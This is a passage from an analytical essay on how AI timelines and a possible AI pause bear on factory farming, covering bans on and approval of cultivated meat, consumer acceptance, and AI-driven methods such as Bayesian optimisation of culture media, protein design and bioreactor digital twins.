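| Example extended to 50 years | 1.5 | 0.15 points | 1.5 points |
| Five years, with AI otherwise certain to end farming at once | 5 | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| 20 years, with every input at its high value | 13 | 1.3 points | 13 points |

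The 50-year row is relevant to Elmore, who asks for an indefinite global pause and whose interviewer raised 50 years as a hypothetical. The required improvement looks small even for a pause that long. Dickens puts the gap between a deep solution to alignment and current techniques at 30 percentage points, about 2,000 times the improvement required for the example pause.

However, that gap applies only to futures in which people survive. If outcomes are judged by the number of animals slaughtered, human extinction counts as good because it ends farming, and this can reverse the result. Excluding futures in which AI progress is slow, people stop it on purpose or nothing dramatic happens, Dickens's estimates put the odds of survival to extinction at 15 to 40, so people survive in about 27% of the remaining cases. Half of those are bad for animals, or about 14% of all the remaining cases. If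 a pause always led to a deep solution, people would always survive, and 20% of cases would be bad for animals.

The bad outcome would therefore become about six percentage points more likely, even though animals would be treated better in each future where people survive. If that outcome meant another 1,000 years of farming, the pause would add roughly 5.4 trillion animals to the expected toll. Dickens does not make this calculation and has reason to reject it, since he expects synthetic meat to replace farming and regards extinction as a catastrophe. But the calculation puts a number on Buhler's objection. An advocate who supports a pause only for the sake of farmed animals has to show that it would improve their treatment enough to offset the greater chance that people survive to farm them. An advocate who also values human lives, or the future lives of animals, can count survival as a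 benefit in itself.

Even if people are sure to survive, the direction of the effect is uncertain. Suppose a pause would either raise or lower the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. With *T* at 1,000 years, the example pause is then worthwhile only if the change is more than 50.75% likely to be for the better. Nobody can judge the distant future precisely enough to tell 50% from 51%, and even Tomasik's considered estimate on a related question is close to even, at 52%.

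A pause could make things worse. A commenter under Elmore's post on digital sentience argues that a long moratorium would require governments, schools and the media to encourage risk aversion, and that this attitude could outlast the ban. The commenter worries about the loss of happy future lives, but a culture suspicious of new technology might also be slower to accept cultivated meat.

The choice of *T* matters just as much. The evidence doesn't set it at 1,000 years, and at a million years the improvement needed falls to 0.000015 percentage points. If the future at stake is large enough, almost any tiny change assumed in its direction outweighs the killing of billions of animals in the next few decades. The harm from delay is also uncertain, but researchers can learn more about it by studying laboratories, prices and what a pause would stop, while they have no comparable way to measure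 a pause's effect on the next thousand years.

An advocate may reasonably give less weight to a benefit that nobody can check. To favour a pause for animals' sake, they would need evidence that it helps animals in particular, for example by giving campaigners time to change how companies train AI to treat animals. The size of the future is not such evidence, because anyone who thought faster AI raised the chance of a good outcome by a hundredth of a percentage point could use the same arithmetic to argue for speed.

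## The argument that law and consumers set the pace

Supporters of fast AI development and supporters of a pause both assume that AI will strongly influence when farmed meat gets a serious competitor. Several animal advocates doubt this. They accept that AI may solve most of the technical problems of cultivated meat, but they expect food agencies, legislators and shoppers to determine how soon people eat it, and they think AI can do little to speed up those decisions. If they are right, animals have less to gain from fast AI and less to lose from a pause than either side assumes.

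When Dwarkesh Patel asked Lewis Bollard whether AI would solve factory farming, Bollard said that even excellent substitutes would meet cultural and political resistance. He has also pointed to the American states that ban cultivated meat and wondered whether companies will be able to sell it anywhere by the time AGI arrives. The blogger who recounted the interview asks for a single example of something ubiquitous that disappeared within ten years. He expects AI to be held back like nuclear power, which supplies only about 9% of the world's electricity after some 70 years because a few accidents frightened the public and lawmakers.

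### Moulange's chain of conditions

Hannah Moulange, a research analyst at Rethink Priorities, gave the most detailed version of this view in a draft she posted in March 2026. She asks what someone must believe to say that AGI would solve cultivated meat. They must believe that enough AI and money will go toward the problem, that AI will finish the science, and that manufacturers will scale up at an affordable cost. They must also believe that regulators will speed up, legislators will reverse their bans, and consumers will choose the product. All this has to happen together, and soon enough to help animals.

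To show how such a chain works, Moulange gives five of the conditions probabilities, which she intends as illustrations, not forecasts. The table lists them beside Moulange and McAuliffe's later judgements about what AI could do in the next five years if AGI does not arrive by then.

| Condition | Moulange's example | Could AI help within five years? |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves the science | 95% | Yes |
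| Manufacturing scales affordably | 85% | Partially |
| Regulators speed up | 50% | Partially |
| Political opposition eases | 40% | Probably not |
| Consumers accept the product | 70% | Unclear |

If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

$$0.95 \times 0.85 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.70 \approx 0.11.$$

If the science and manufacturing were certain to succeed, the probability would rise only from 11% to 14%, while certainty on the other three factors would raise it to 81%. On these numbers, people who work on laws and public opinion can improve the odds far more than people who build AI.

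The steps probably aren't independent, though, and the result depends heavily on how correlated they are. Suppose that two futures are equally likely. In the favorable one, the chances for the regulatory, political and consumer steps are 80%, 70% and 90%. In the unfavorable one, they are 20%, 10% and 50%. The averages are the same as in Moulange's example, but the chance that all five steps succeed rises to about 21%, because conditions that favor one step tend to favor the others. However strong the correlation, that chance can't exceed 40%, the chance of the least likely step.

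Moulange points out that success at one step may make another less likely. If factories multiply quickly, cultivated meat becomes a credible threat to farmers, who may fight it harder. If the chance of political opposition easing fell from 40% to 30% because of technical success, the result would be about 8.5%.

The chain also makes failure look more final than it would be. A commenter objects that these outcomes aren't decided once and for all, because legislators may pass bans, repeal them and pass them again before matters settle. A ban in one state also doesn't affect shoppers in the next. The 11% is therefore closer to the chance of quick success everywhere than to the chance that cultivated meat spares many animals.

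A delay would still do harm even if the chance that every step succeeds were only 11%. If that success meant replacing farmed meat completely, the five-year example pause, with a pass-through of 0.3, would have an expected toll of about 14 billion land animals. That is slightly more than the 12.8 billion in the original example, which already used a cautious estimate of what AI would achieve.

### Bans and naming rules

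Eight American states prohibit the sale of cultivated meat. Florida and Alabama acted first, in 2024, followed by Mississippi, Montana, Indiana, Nebraska and Texas in 2025 and South Dakota in 2026. Some counts from this spring list only seven because they leave out South Dakota, whose law was signed in March and took effect in July. Ojo, in *8 States Now Ban Lab-Grown Meat*, still counted eight in late November. About 75 million people live in these states, or 21.5% of Americans by Moulange and McAuliffe's estimate.

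The eight laws differ in scope and duration. Texas forbids only the sale, while most of the others also forbid production. Alabama lets universities and government bodies continue research. Three will expire unless legislators renew them: Indiana's in June 2027, Texas's in September 2027 and South Dakota's in June 2031. *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation*, by Stone, Christopherson and Whitest, also lists Louisiana provisions that would take effect only if the Supreme Court ruled that states may prohibit such foods.

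Officials have been open about their motives. Florida's agriculture commissioner, Wilton Simpson, who owns a farm, argued that farmers needed protection from an influx of manufactured meat, according to WLRN's *Appeals court upholds Florida’s ban on lab-grown meat* (2026). Governor Ron DeSantis presented the ban as resistance to a "global elite" with authoritarian goals. A better AI model seems unlikely to change either motive. Moulange and McAuliffe suggest that advocates could use AI to spot bills early and find persuadable legislators, but the meat industry could use the same tools to defend the bans.

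Companies have challenged bans in court, so far without getting one lifted. Upside Foods, a Californian producer of cultivated chicken, argued that federal poultry law overrides Florida's ban, but a federal appeals court rejected this in March 2026. As Mondaq's *Lab-Grown Meat Meets The Supremacy Clause* explains, the judges distinguished between regulating how a plant operates, which only the federal government may do, and banning a product, which states may do. Other appeals courts had used the same distinction to uphold state bans on horsemeat.

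Upside also argues that Florida unconstitutionally discriminates against out-of-state businesses, and it cites officials' remarks about protecting local farmers as evidence. That claim was still before a judge in July, according to National Law Review's *Florida Officials Urge Federal Judge to Dismiss Constitutional Challenge to Cultivated-Meat Ban* (2026). A judge in Texas let a similar claim proceed in January but left the ban there in force, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Challenge to Texas lab-grown meat ban can move forward, federal judge says* (2026). A win in either state would help companies challenge the other bans.

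Labelling laws are more common than bans. Stone and colleagues count 21 states that regulate what companies may call alternative proteins. Some forbid the word "meat", and others allow it with a qualifier such as "lab-grown". When Indiana's ban expires, sellers there will have to print "This is an imitation meat product" on the package.

In 2026 the European Union adopted a rule that lets sellers of plant-based and cultivated products use "burger", "sausage", "mince" and "nuggets", but not "chicken", "beef", "pork" or "bacon". The rule has no immediate effect on cultivated meat, because the EU has not approved any for sale. Italy and Hungary, with about 15% of the EU's population, have banned it anyway. Romania has proposed a ban, and a 2023 French bill did not progress. Moulange and McAuliffe note that the national bans may be unenforceable because the governments did not notify the EU.

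The vote on approval is the greater danger for producers. After the European Food Safety Authority has assessed a new food, the European Commission drafts an act to approve it, and a committee of all the member states votes. Four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can block the act, and abstentions count as votes against. Italy, France and Austria, which wrote a joint note of concern in January 2024, have around 30% between them. One commenter calculates that Hungary and Romania would take them past 35%. Experts whom Moulange and McAuliffe interviewed see a real risk of an EU-wide ban.

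### Whether a ban on cheaper meat can last

The bans now have almost no effect on voters, because hardly anyone could buy cultivated meat even if it were legal. Their popularity today is therefore poor evidence of whether voters would still support them once shoppers could save money by buying cultivated meat in another state.

The commenter who doubts the chain of probabilities also thinks such bans would not last for decades. He compares farming to coal and doubts that governments can protect a more expensive, dirtier industry indefinitely. He expects farmers to protest and the EU to make sales difficult without banning them. Governments would then find it easier to pay farmers than to keep a cheaper product out, and eventually few people would want to work in livestock sheds. Within the EU, a company with an approved product could also challenge national bans in court, because member states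 share a single market.

Some evidence suggests that support for bans is shallow. State cattle associations backed the Florida and Alabama laws, but Fortune (2024) reported that the national meat industry does not support bans. Large meat companies might gain from cultivated meat, since they could patent their methods. WTKR's *Lab-grown meat* reports that farmers and cattlemen in Virginia asked for labels and said they accept a market that includes cultivated meat. Arizona also chose a labelling law in June.

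South Dakota's ban on lab-grown meat was a compromise. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium*, Governor Larry Rhoden first vetoed a permanent ban, saying the state should not ban lawful products that he personally would not eat. Legislators then cut the replacement ban from ten years to five.

Moulange sees the same economic pressure but is less sure of its effect. States that allow cultivated meat could attract jobs and tax revenue, which makes a ban costlier to keep. But a more successful product also frightens more farmers, and farmers who could lose their living have a stronger reason to lobby than shoppers who would save a little on food. European restrictions on genetically modified crops have lasted a long time, although the commenter thinks this is because few people campaigned for the crops.

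The expiry of Indiana's and Texas's laws in 2027 will give an early indication of political mood, but it will not test the economic argument, which applies only once cultivated meat is cheap. Even a temporary ban could do great harm. If a ban ends ten years after competitive products arrive, farms in that state will have raised animals for ten years longer than necessary.

### Why approval is slow

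Producers need regulatory approval even where no legislator wants a ban. At an industry conference in 2026, company leaders had to choose between fast-track approval, a 100,000-litre bioreactor and far cheaper culture medium. Most chose approval, because it would let them earn revenue, reassure investors and find out what customers think.

Missing data accounts for much of the wait. Moulange and McAuliffe cite an analysis of 292 applications for new foods in the EU, in which the food safety authority asked for more data 2.7 times per application on average. Answering those requests took 47% of the evaluation time. This is not specific to cultivated meat, but its producers have the added difficulty of describing how they will make the product at commercial scale before they have sales to pay for building at that scale. Approval covers one product made in one way, so a company that finds a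 better cell line or a cheaper medium may have to apply again.

AI can help companies design safety tests and check their paperwork, and the US Food and Drug Administration has given its staff AI tools for reviews and summaries. Moulange and McAuliffe estimate that if AI halved the time companies spend preparing applications and officials spend evaluating them, it would save six to 12 months of a process that takes about two and a half years. They call these assumptions optimistic. Officials must still sign the decision, and their agency will get more blame for quickly approving an unsafe food than for delaying a safe one.

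Two and a half years is short, however, compared with the roughly 15 years that the roadmap post allowed for AI to work out the technology. Approval seriously delays companies when they have to repeat it. A producer that needed three approvals in a row, for three versions of its process, would spend seven and a half years on them. AI might save one and a half to three of those years.

The United States fits poorly with the view that law sets the pace. Five companies have clearance to sell there, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Challenge to Texas lab-grown meat ban can move forward, federal judge says*, and nearly four in five Americans live in states without a ban. Yet Ojo, citing a legislative tracker, reports that nobody in the country was producing lab-grown meat for sale in April 2026 (this may not count fish, such as the salmon that one of the five companies makes). Something other than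 the law must be holding these companies back, most obviously manufacturing costs and a shortage of money. Bans and slow approvals may account for part of that shortage by scaring investors away.

Observant Muslims and Jews would also want a religious authority to certify the meat as halal or kosher. Certification raises questions that a food agency does not decide, such as whether it matters that the cells came from a living animal. Believers have to accept the answers, so faster analysis would not settle these questions.

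### What shoppers say and what they buy

Sales of cultivated meat have been too small to show whether it displaces anything. The Californian company Mission Barns sold meatballs at one grocery shop in Berkeley for a single day, 1 November 2025. Opeyemi's *Lab-Grown Meat Is Hitting Grocery Shelves* describes them as plant protein with cultivated pork fat, priced at $13.99 for a pack of eight. The Defender's *Is Lab-Grown Meat Dead?*, an article hostile to the industry, relays a *Harper's Magazine* report that only one shop in the world, a butcher's in Singapore, now sells cultivated meat.

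Researchers mostly have to rely on what people say they would do, which can be misleading. In one experiment that Moulange and McAuliffe describe, 59% of the meals people chose hypothetically were meat-free, compared with 36% of the meals actually sold. Cultivated meat was not on the menu, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks people whether they would try it.

With that caution, the studies that Moulange and McAuliffe review give a mixed picture:

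- Among Americans who were unlikely to try cultivated meat, 37% said they preferred conventional meat and 36% did not think the product natural. Another 26% wanted to help farmers, and 25% expected to dislike the taste or texture.
- A survey of 100 people in Singapore who had bought cultivated chicken found an average willingness to eat it again of 4.41 out of 5. Buyers had to register in advance, so they were keen to begin with.
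- In a tasting experiment, people rated a burger more highly when they believed that it was cultivated, although both burgers were conventional. The researchers had served the supposedly cultivated one in smaller pieces, which may have made it seem special.
- Only about 9% of people in another study refused plant-based meat but said they would buy cultivated meat, and a further 9% said they might. This weakens the hope that cultivated meat will win over people whom plant-based products can't reach.

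A meta-analysis also found that distrust of food technology strongly predicts rejection. If so, a better recipe would solve only part of the problem. The tasting experiment suggests that the label need not put everyone off, but people who agree to taste cultivated meat in a study have already overcome some reluctance.

Plant-based milk has a longer record. It made up 15% of American milk sales in 2023, up from about 6% a decade earlier, according to Fortune, citing figures from the Department of Agriculture and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternative proteins. If its share kept rising by 0.9 percentage points a year, it would take almost 40 more years to reach half the market. A product that was both cheaper than milk and indistinguishable from it might spread faster. The 15% share also overstates how much cow's milk has been replaced if some buyers drink both.

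People disagree about how much price matters. One commenter expects shoppers who see two identical packs to take the one that costs 25 cents less, and doubts that people can fear a new food if they don't notice it is new. But labelling laws prevent the packs from looking identical, so shoppers could see which food is new. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* argues that price might not decide the matter in a very rich future. If a year's farmed meat cost $10 and a year's cultivated meat cost $10.25, a millionaire would buy whichever he liked better. The post cites a figure that only 13% of today's consumers would prefer cultivated meat.

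The example also counts against farmed meat, because people that rich would hardly notice the price of sparing an animal. Their choice would depend on their tastes, and the surveys measure the tastes of people who have mostly never seen the product, let alone grown up with it.

### Whether today's institutions would outlast AGI

Michael Dickens rejects the scenario that Moulange's argument assumes. She defines AGI as AI that does competent to expert work across many fields, and leaves uncontrollable superintelligence aside. Dickens expects superintelligence to follow AGI quickly unless society deliberately stops it, and once it arrived, "regulators" and "political opposition" would no longer mean much. Even without superintelligence, he argues, AI that matched the best 1% of workers and ran cheaply in any number of copies would put nearly everybody out of work. He finds it hard to believe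 that a state legislature would keep blocking cultivated meat when unemployment was close to 100%.

Moulange concedes that most of her conclusions fail if superintelligence arrives soon after AGI. She chose the narrower case because she finds it plausible and it leads to practical advice. Dickens answers that assuming institutions will not change is also a prediction, and an improbable one. If nobody can foresee how politics will change, he says, an honest analysis would call the steps in the argument about regulators, bans and consumers too hard to predict. He suggests assuming that the first AGI becomes a world government with values set by its written constitution. He thinks this is also unlikely, but more likely than a world where technology advances rapidly and nothing else changes.

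Moulange's last answer is that institutions and tastes may be slow to change, at least for a while. Old rules may persist, people may insist on a human making the final decision, and some will want the food they know however rich they become. She only needs to show that this is plausible enough to prepare for.

Dickens is persuasive about the long run, since it would be strange if mass unemployment left food law untouched. But a transformed government would not necessarily permit cultivated meat, and Dickens gives no assurance that whoever holds power will care about animals. His objection therefore removes the basis for Moulange's 40% without justifying a higher number. Moulange's argument is stronger for the years between the first very capable systems and any such upheaval, and their main disagreement is about how long that period will last.

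### How much of a delay the law would absorb

Slow laws reduce the harm a pause does to animals only if legal and technical work proceed at the same time. Suppose that, without a pause, the technology would be ready in 2040, and regulators, legislators and shoppers in 2043. Cultivated meat would then start to sell widely in 2043. If a pause delayed the technology by five years, to 2045, animals would wait two extra years instead of five, because the technology would have gone unused for three years anyway.

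If the legal and social work takes three years and can begin only when the product exists, cultivated meat still takes off in 2043 without the pause but not until 2048 with it, so the animals wait the full five years. Delaying AI would postpone the result by just as much even if AI were the quickest step in the process.

Moulange says the steps happen broadly in sequence. This supports her warning that success would take years, but it weakens the claim that the speed of AI matters little, because approval and habits both depend on the technology. Regulators want to know how a company will produce at scale, and people have to eat something repeatedly before it becomes normal. Political campaigners, however, can oppose a ban, defend an approval process or challenge a naming rule long before anybody has a cheap product to sell, and Moulange and McAuliffe want funders to begin by preventing further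 bans.

If those campaigns succeeded, the timing of AI would matter more. In the first example, if campaigners removed the legal and consumer barriers by 2038, only the technology would still be missing, and a five-year delay to it would delay cultivated meat by the full five years.

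## What AI adds to alternative protein research

If campaigners get the bans lifted and the approvals shortened, how soon cheap alternatives arrive will depend mainly on the technology. AI could make them arrive sooner. Many of the useful AI tools in laboratories are statistical methods or specialised models of proteins and bioreactors, some of them small enough to run on a desktop computer. Frontier systems serve mostly as assistants that write code, read papers and plan experiments. Researchers have measured some of the gains, but others are only company claims or are still proposals.

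### Finding a cheaper culture medium

Culture medium is the best-documented case, and it matters because medium has usually been the largest running cost of cultivated meat. A typical medium contains 20 to 50 components, according to *A data-driven evaluation of optimization techniques in cell culture media* (Parsaee, Stahn and colleagues, 2026), and biologists only partly understand how they interact. Testing every combination of 30 components at three concentrations each would take about 206 trillion recipes. Researchers have traditionally used a method called design of experiments, in which they choose a manageable set of recipes in advance, spread across the possible range, and fit a simple curve to the results. Because the set is fixed, they keep testing recipes that early results suggest are unpromising.

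Bayesian optimisation chooses the recipes a few at a time:

1. Researchers pick some starting recipes that differ widely from one another.
2. They grow cells in each one and measure the growth.
3. They fit a model to the results, usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar growth. For any untested recipe it gives a predicted growth, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which is larger for recipes unlike those already tested.
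4. A formula scores the untested recipes. Researchers grow cells in the ones with the highest scores, add the results to the data and fit the model again.

A common score is the expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe should beat the best result so far, *f*⁺, with a failure to beat it counting as zero:

$$EI = (\mu - f^{+})\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f^{+}}{\sigma}.$$

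Here Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best growth so far is 1.00. Recipe A resembles the current best, with a predicted growth of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so it scores 0.054. Recipe B is unlike anything tested, with a predicted growth of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so it scores 0.096. Researchers would test B first because, although it will probably do worse than A, it has a real chance of doing much better.

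In *Multi‐objective Bayesian algorithm automatically discovers low‐cost high‐growth serum‐free media*, Cosenza, Block and colleagues (2023) used a version of this method that looks for high growth and low cost together. They grew mouse muscle cells in media that varied in 26 ingredients or groups of ingredients. None of the media contained serum, the animal blood product that older media relied on. They began with ten recipes and then tested 12 batches of 15, or 190 recipes in all. In each batch, they gave 12 recipes a quick chemical test after 72 hours. Because cells that grow fast at first may not keep it up, they tested the other three for longer, counting the cells after 72 hours, moving them to fresh medium and counting them again after another 72.

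The fastest-growing recipe produced 184% more growth than the control medium and cost 71% more, so the same amount of growth cost about 40% less. Another recipe produced 23% more growth than the control at a lower cost. The study's text gives that cost as 62.5% of the control's, but its listed costs, 0.09 and 0.24, make it 37.5%, so 62.5% was probably the saving.

The gains did not carry over to cattle cells. None of the team's best media kept bovine muscle stem cells growing through repeated transfers to fresh medium. The study also did not compare its search with a conventional one, although in earlier work the same group had needed 38% fewer experiments than an efficient conventional design.

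Parsaee and colleagues made a broader comparison in August 2026. They fitted models to six published datasets and used different search methods to look for the best recipe in the simulated results. Conventional designs needed two to three times as many tests as Bayesian optimisation with a simple Gaussian process. Methods that used neural networks or combined several models generally did worse than the simple Gaussian process, so a more sophisticated model is not necessarily better with only a few dozen data points. The simulation may have left out some of the irregularities of real experiments. None of the datasets came from an animal that people commonly eat, because no such dataset is public.

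Other laboratories have measured gains too. In *Accelerating cell culture media development using Bayesian optimization-based iterative experimental design*, Narayanan, Hinckley and colleagues (2025) needed 24 experiments to find a blend of four commercial media that kept 75–80% of human blood cells alive for three days, compared with about 60% in the individual media. They say their method took three to 30 times fewer experiments than conventional designs, but they calculated the conventional number and did not run those experiments. *Towards Cost-Effective and Sustainable Media Formulations for Terrestrial and Aquatic Cellular Agriculture* reports that an AI-tuned medium with less serum raised the growth rate of zebrafish cells by more than 50%. *Fetal bovine serum*, a review of ways to replace serum, cautions that a machine-learning model of zebrafish medium may be overfitted, meaning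 it fits the quirks of its own data and predicts new results badly.

Researchers have also made good progress without AI, and with more relevant cells. *Metabolomic characterisation to inform serum free proliferation* (2026), a thesis, analysed what bovine muscle cells lacked and added two cheap nutrients, carnitine and betaine. The cells then doubled every 34.8 hours, down from 48. *A repurposing screen of 29 media mixtures* describes a similar search that took 27 experiments and raised the density of chicken cells by 40.7%. Tavsanli, Milkevych and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the MyoFusion Media*, used conventional designs to develop a serum-free medium in which bovine cells turn into muscle. These results are not comparable, since each team started from a different medium, but they suggest that the field would keep advancing without AI.

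Studies have shown that AI can help improve culture medium, though mostly for cells not intended as food. This requires only a modest, specialised model. Cosenza and colleagues ran theirs on a single desktop workstation with 32 gigabytes of memory. Companies' results are harder to establish. Multus, which develops media, describes a platform that learns from thousands of automated experiments. The cultivated meat company Clever Carnivore credits AI with part of its cost reductions but, as Moulange and McAuliffe note, gives few details.

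### Designing growth factors and food proteins

Growth factors make up most of the cost of many media. With every ingredient at its maximum in the Cosenza study, one growth factor, FGF2, would account for about 63% of the cost. Some growth factors also break down quickly in a warm bioreactor, so producers have to keep adding more. A longer-lasting version would save money even if it cost the same per gram.

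A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction works out the shape from the chain. AlphaFold, a specialised model from Google DeepMind, learned to do this from structures that biologists had measured and from families of related proteins. Researchers can use the predicted shape to see which parts of a growth factor touch the cell and should stay as they are, and which parts they might safely change.

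Generative protein design works in the other direction. A researcher specifies a shape or a target for the protein to bind to, and a model generates new chains that might fit. The researcher then runs a structure predictor on these candidates, discards those that seem unlikely to fold properly, and has microbes make the rest for testing. This narrows the search. A chain of 150 amino acids has 2,850 possible single changes and about four million possible pairs of changes, far more than a laboratory could make one by one.

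Redesigning a growth factor can bring large gains. In 2018, Czech researchers used computer calculations and comparisons with related proteins to choose nine changes to FGF2, which extended its working life at body temperature from about ten hours to more than a week. They used older methods, before generative models were in wide use. The better evidence for generative design comes from medicine. DeepMind reported in 2024 that its AlphaProteo model had designed proteins that bound to seven of eight chosen targets. The share of designs that worked in the laboratory ranged from 9% to 88%, depending on the target. Designing a protein that binds to a target is easier than designing a replacement growth factor, which has to attach to a cell, send the right signal and survive for days in warm liquid.

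Moulange and McAuliffe found no publication or announcement showing that a cultivated meat company uses AlphaFold, AlphaProteo or a similar tool. They think such models could help stabilise growth factors and design proteins for scaffolds, but this is still a proposal. The models need measurements of which proteins survive at which temperatures, and New Harvest's Artificial Intelligence in Cellular Agriculture Initiative has been building an open dataset of these measurements since January 2025. Makers of other food ingredients claim to be further along. Shiru, for example, says it uses AlphaFold's structures to find natural proteins that could replace animal ingredients. All of this work relies on specialised models, although a frontier model can help a newcomer run them.

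### Engineering microbes for precision fermentation

A company that wants a microbe to produce milk protein inserts the gene for the protein and then tries to raise the output. The company can change how strongly the microbe expresses the gene, how many copies it carries, how it moves the finished protein out of the cell, and which other processes compete for the same raw materials. Ten such choices with five options each give almost ten million possible strains.

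AI-guided strain engineering works much like Bayesian optimisation of recipes. Researchers build some strains, measure how much each one produces, and train a model to predict output from the genetic changes. They then use the predictions to choose the most promising strains to build, and retrain the model with the results. In one yeast experiment, the best designs produced up to 74% more tryptophan, an amino acid, than the best strain in the training data. For animal proteins in food, however, the public evidence consists largely of company announcements, such as Ginkgo Bioworks' agreement to use its AI platform to find strains for Vivici, a whey protein maker.

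Companies can also improve the microbe's food. Narayanan and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to choose sugars and other carbon sources for a yeast commonly used to produce proteins. The yeast made 1.5 times as much human serum albumin, a blood protein, as it did on one standard recipe and twice as much as on another. It made three times as much of an antibody as on one standard recipe, but the improvement over the other was not statistically significant. They concluded that each protein runs into limits inside the yeast that better food alone cannot remove, which is a reason to engineer the strain as well. *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* describes a similar exercise with the bacterium *E. coli*. After 81 trial cultures with 31 ingredients, a neural network and Bayesian optimisation together found a recipe that produced 1.4 times as much of a test protein as the best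 of those trials.

These gains help, but combining them doesn't simply multiply their effects. A strain that produces twice as much as the original in the old medium may have no advantage over it in a new medium if the new strain and the new medium relieve the same shortage.

### Formulating plant-based food

The ingredients of plant-based meat are already cheap and safe to eat, but it is difficult to make them taste and feel like meat. Many producers use extrusion, in which a machine heats moist plant protein and forces it through a shaped opening so that it sets into fibres. The result depends on the protein, temperature, pressure, moisture, screw speed and shape of the opening. A small change in any of these can spoil the texture, and each trial uses ingredients and time on an expensive machine.

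A formulation model learns from past trials how recipes and machine settings relate to measured properties such as hardness and chewiness, and sometimes to human tasters' scores. Developers then measure these properties in a piece of chicken and use the model to find the plant recipe that should come closest. They make a few of the suggested recipes, taste them and add the results to the data.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this. *Artificial Intelligence for Food Innovation* (2025) cites studies that use machine learning to predict how plant proteins flow and how ingredients from several crops behave in food. Claims about finished products come mainly from companies. NotCo, a Chilean food company, says its Giuseppe platform came up with the idea of putting cabbage and pineapple in a plant-based milk. These surprising ingredients show that the software searches widely, but not that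 the milk tastes better or took less time to develop.

Predicting what people will like is the least certain step. NECTAR, an organisation that works on the taste of alternative proteins, is collecting data that link the composition of plant-based products to tasters' reactions, and Moulange and McAuliffe think the approach could extend to cultivated meat. They also cite Weinstock, who doubts that AI will be able to predict human taste and advises companies to keep using human panels. Until somebody tests the predictions on new products, replacing tasters with a model remains a proposal. All of these models are specialised and were trained on food data that a general system would not have.

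### Predicting what happens in a larger bioreactor

Besides waste, oxygen is a reason why cells that thrive in a flask can fail in a large tank. In a steady state, the oxygen that enters the liquid must match what the cells use:

$$k\,(C^{*} - C) = q\,X.$$

Here *k* is the rate at which oxygen passes from bubbles into the liquid, *C*\* is the most oxygen the liquid can hold, *C* is the amount it contains, *q* is the oxygen each cell uses and *X* is the number of cells per litre. If a bigger tank halves *k* and nothing else changes, it can support only half as many cells per litre. Engineers can stir harder, but this may damage animal cells, which are fragile.

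A digital twin is a computer model that combines many such equations with data from a real process. Where no good equation exists, for example for how waste products change how fast a cell takes up nutrients, machine learning can estimate the relationship from past runs. Engineers use the twin to test a different temperature, feeding schedule or stirring speed before spending money on a real batch.

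A twin also needs current measurements of the culture as it changes. *Lessons Learned from Deploying Adaptive Machine Learning Agents with Limited Data* (2025) tested models that estimate quantities such as glucose and lactate from how the liquid scatters laser light. One type was trained on 34 earlier bioreactor runs and then left unchanged. Another started from a single run and updated as new data came in, and a third built a new model for each prediction from the most similar past data. The two adaptive types performed better when the medium and feeding schedule were new. This is encouraging for cultivated meat, where processes change often and few companies have 34 comparable runs. However, the test used industrial cultures and measured only how well the models monitored them.

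In cultivated meat, the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Gourmey, which makes cultivated duck, and its partner DeepLife say they already use their digital twin of bird cells to inform commercial-scale production. Magic Valley, an Australian company, expects its AI partnership to cut waste and development time. Neither claim is backed by a published comparison of a model's predictions for a large tank with the actual results. Moulange and McAuliffe report that each increase in tank size still requires real runs, so using a digital twin to skip a size is only a proposal. Building such a twin takes a specialised model, a good deal of engineering and data from large tanks, the kind of data the industry has least of.

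### Why companies use so little of it

Moulange and McAuliffe's report for Rethink Priorities, published in June 2026, is the fullest attempt to find out how much of this is in use at companies. They read academic papers, industry reports and news coverage, attended a conference on sustainable protein, and interviewed five people from companies, universities and nonprofits. Outside experts checked a draft. Their review was not systematic, and they caution that failing to find an example of a use does not mean there is none. Their judgements describe the situation in April 2026 and look five years ahead, assuming no AGI.

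| Bottleneck for cultivated meat | Is AI already helping? | Could it help within five years? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing cells and medium | Partially | Yes |
| Making the science work at scale | Partially | Yes |
| Matching the taste and texture of meat | No | Yes |
| Producing at a profit | Partially | Partially |
| Making equipment and factories cheaper | No | Unclear, probably not |
| Getting regulatory approval | Partially | Partially |
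| Avoiding political bans | No | Probably not |
| Winning over consumers | No | Unclear |
| Raising money | No | Unclear, probably not |

AI could help most with the problems at the top of the table, but Moulange and McAuliffe found few companies using it even for those. Some firms have lowered ingredient prices, but there is little evidence that AI was the cause. The cheaper bioreactors also seem to have come from engineers' choices of materials and sterilisation methods.

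The main obstacle is the shortage of data, which Bollard also described. A model can learn how a medium affects the taste of meat, or how cells behave in tanks of different sizes, only if somebody has measured it, and the measurements are expensive. Secrecy may also lead each newcomer to repeat its competitors' mistakes. Several experts told Moulange and McAuliffe that the modelling would often be fairly easy if open datasets existed. This fits the Parsaee study, in which a simple model did best and no public data on edible species were available.

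Money and staff are also short. Investment in cultivated meat fell from roughly $1 billion in 2021 to $74 million in 2025. A company struggling to pay for its next tank is unlikely to fund experiments that mainly produce training data, and a start-up with a handful of employees may have nobody who can run a protein model. AI may make the funding shortage worse, because about half of the world's venture capital in 2025 went to AI-related companies.

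Actual use of AI may be higher than it appears. Employees of cultivated meat companies were reluctant to talk about AI, either because they regard it as a trade secret or because they have little to report. Companies seeking investors have a reason to publicize progress, but they can announce a cheaper growth medium without explaining how they found it.

Some nonprofits are trying to make more data public. The Bezos Earth Fund's *Cell Meat AI* describes a grant to New Harvest for an open hub of datasets and tools. The Good Food Institute (GFI) bought bovine cell lines and their serum-free medium from SCiFi Foods, a start-up that was closing down, and arranged for Tufts University to distribute them. Ten academic institutions and six companies soon showed interest, according to GFI's *Cultivated meat research just got a major boost*. Shared cells make results from different laboratories easier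 to combine.

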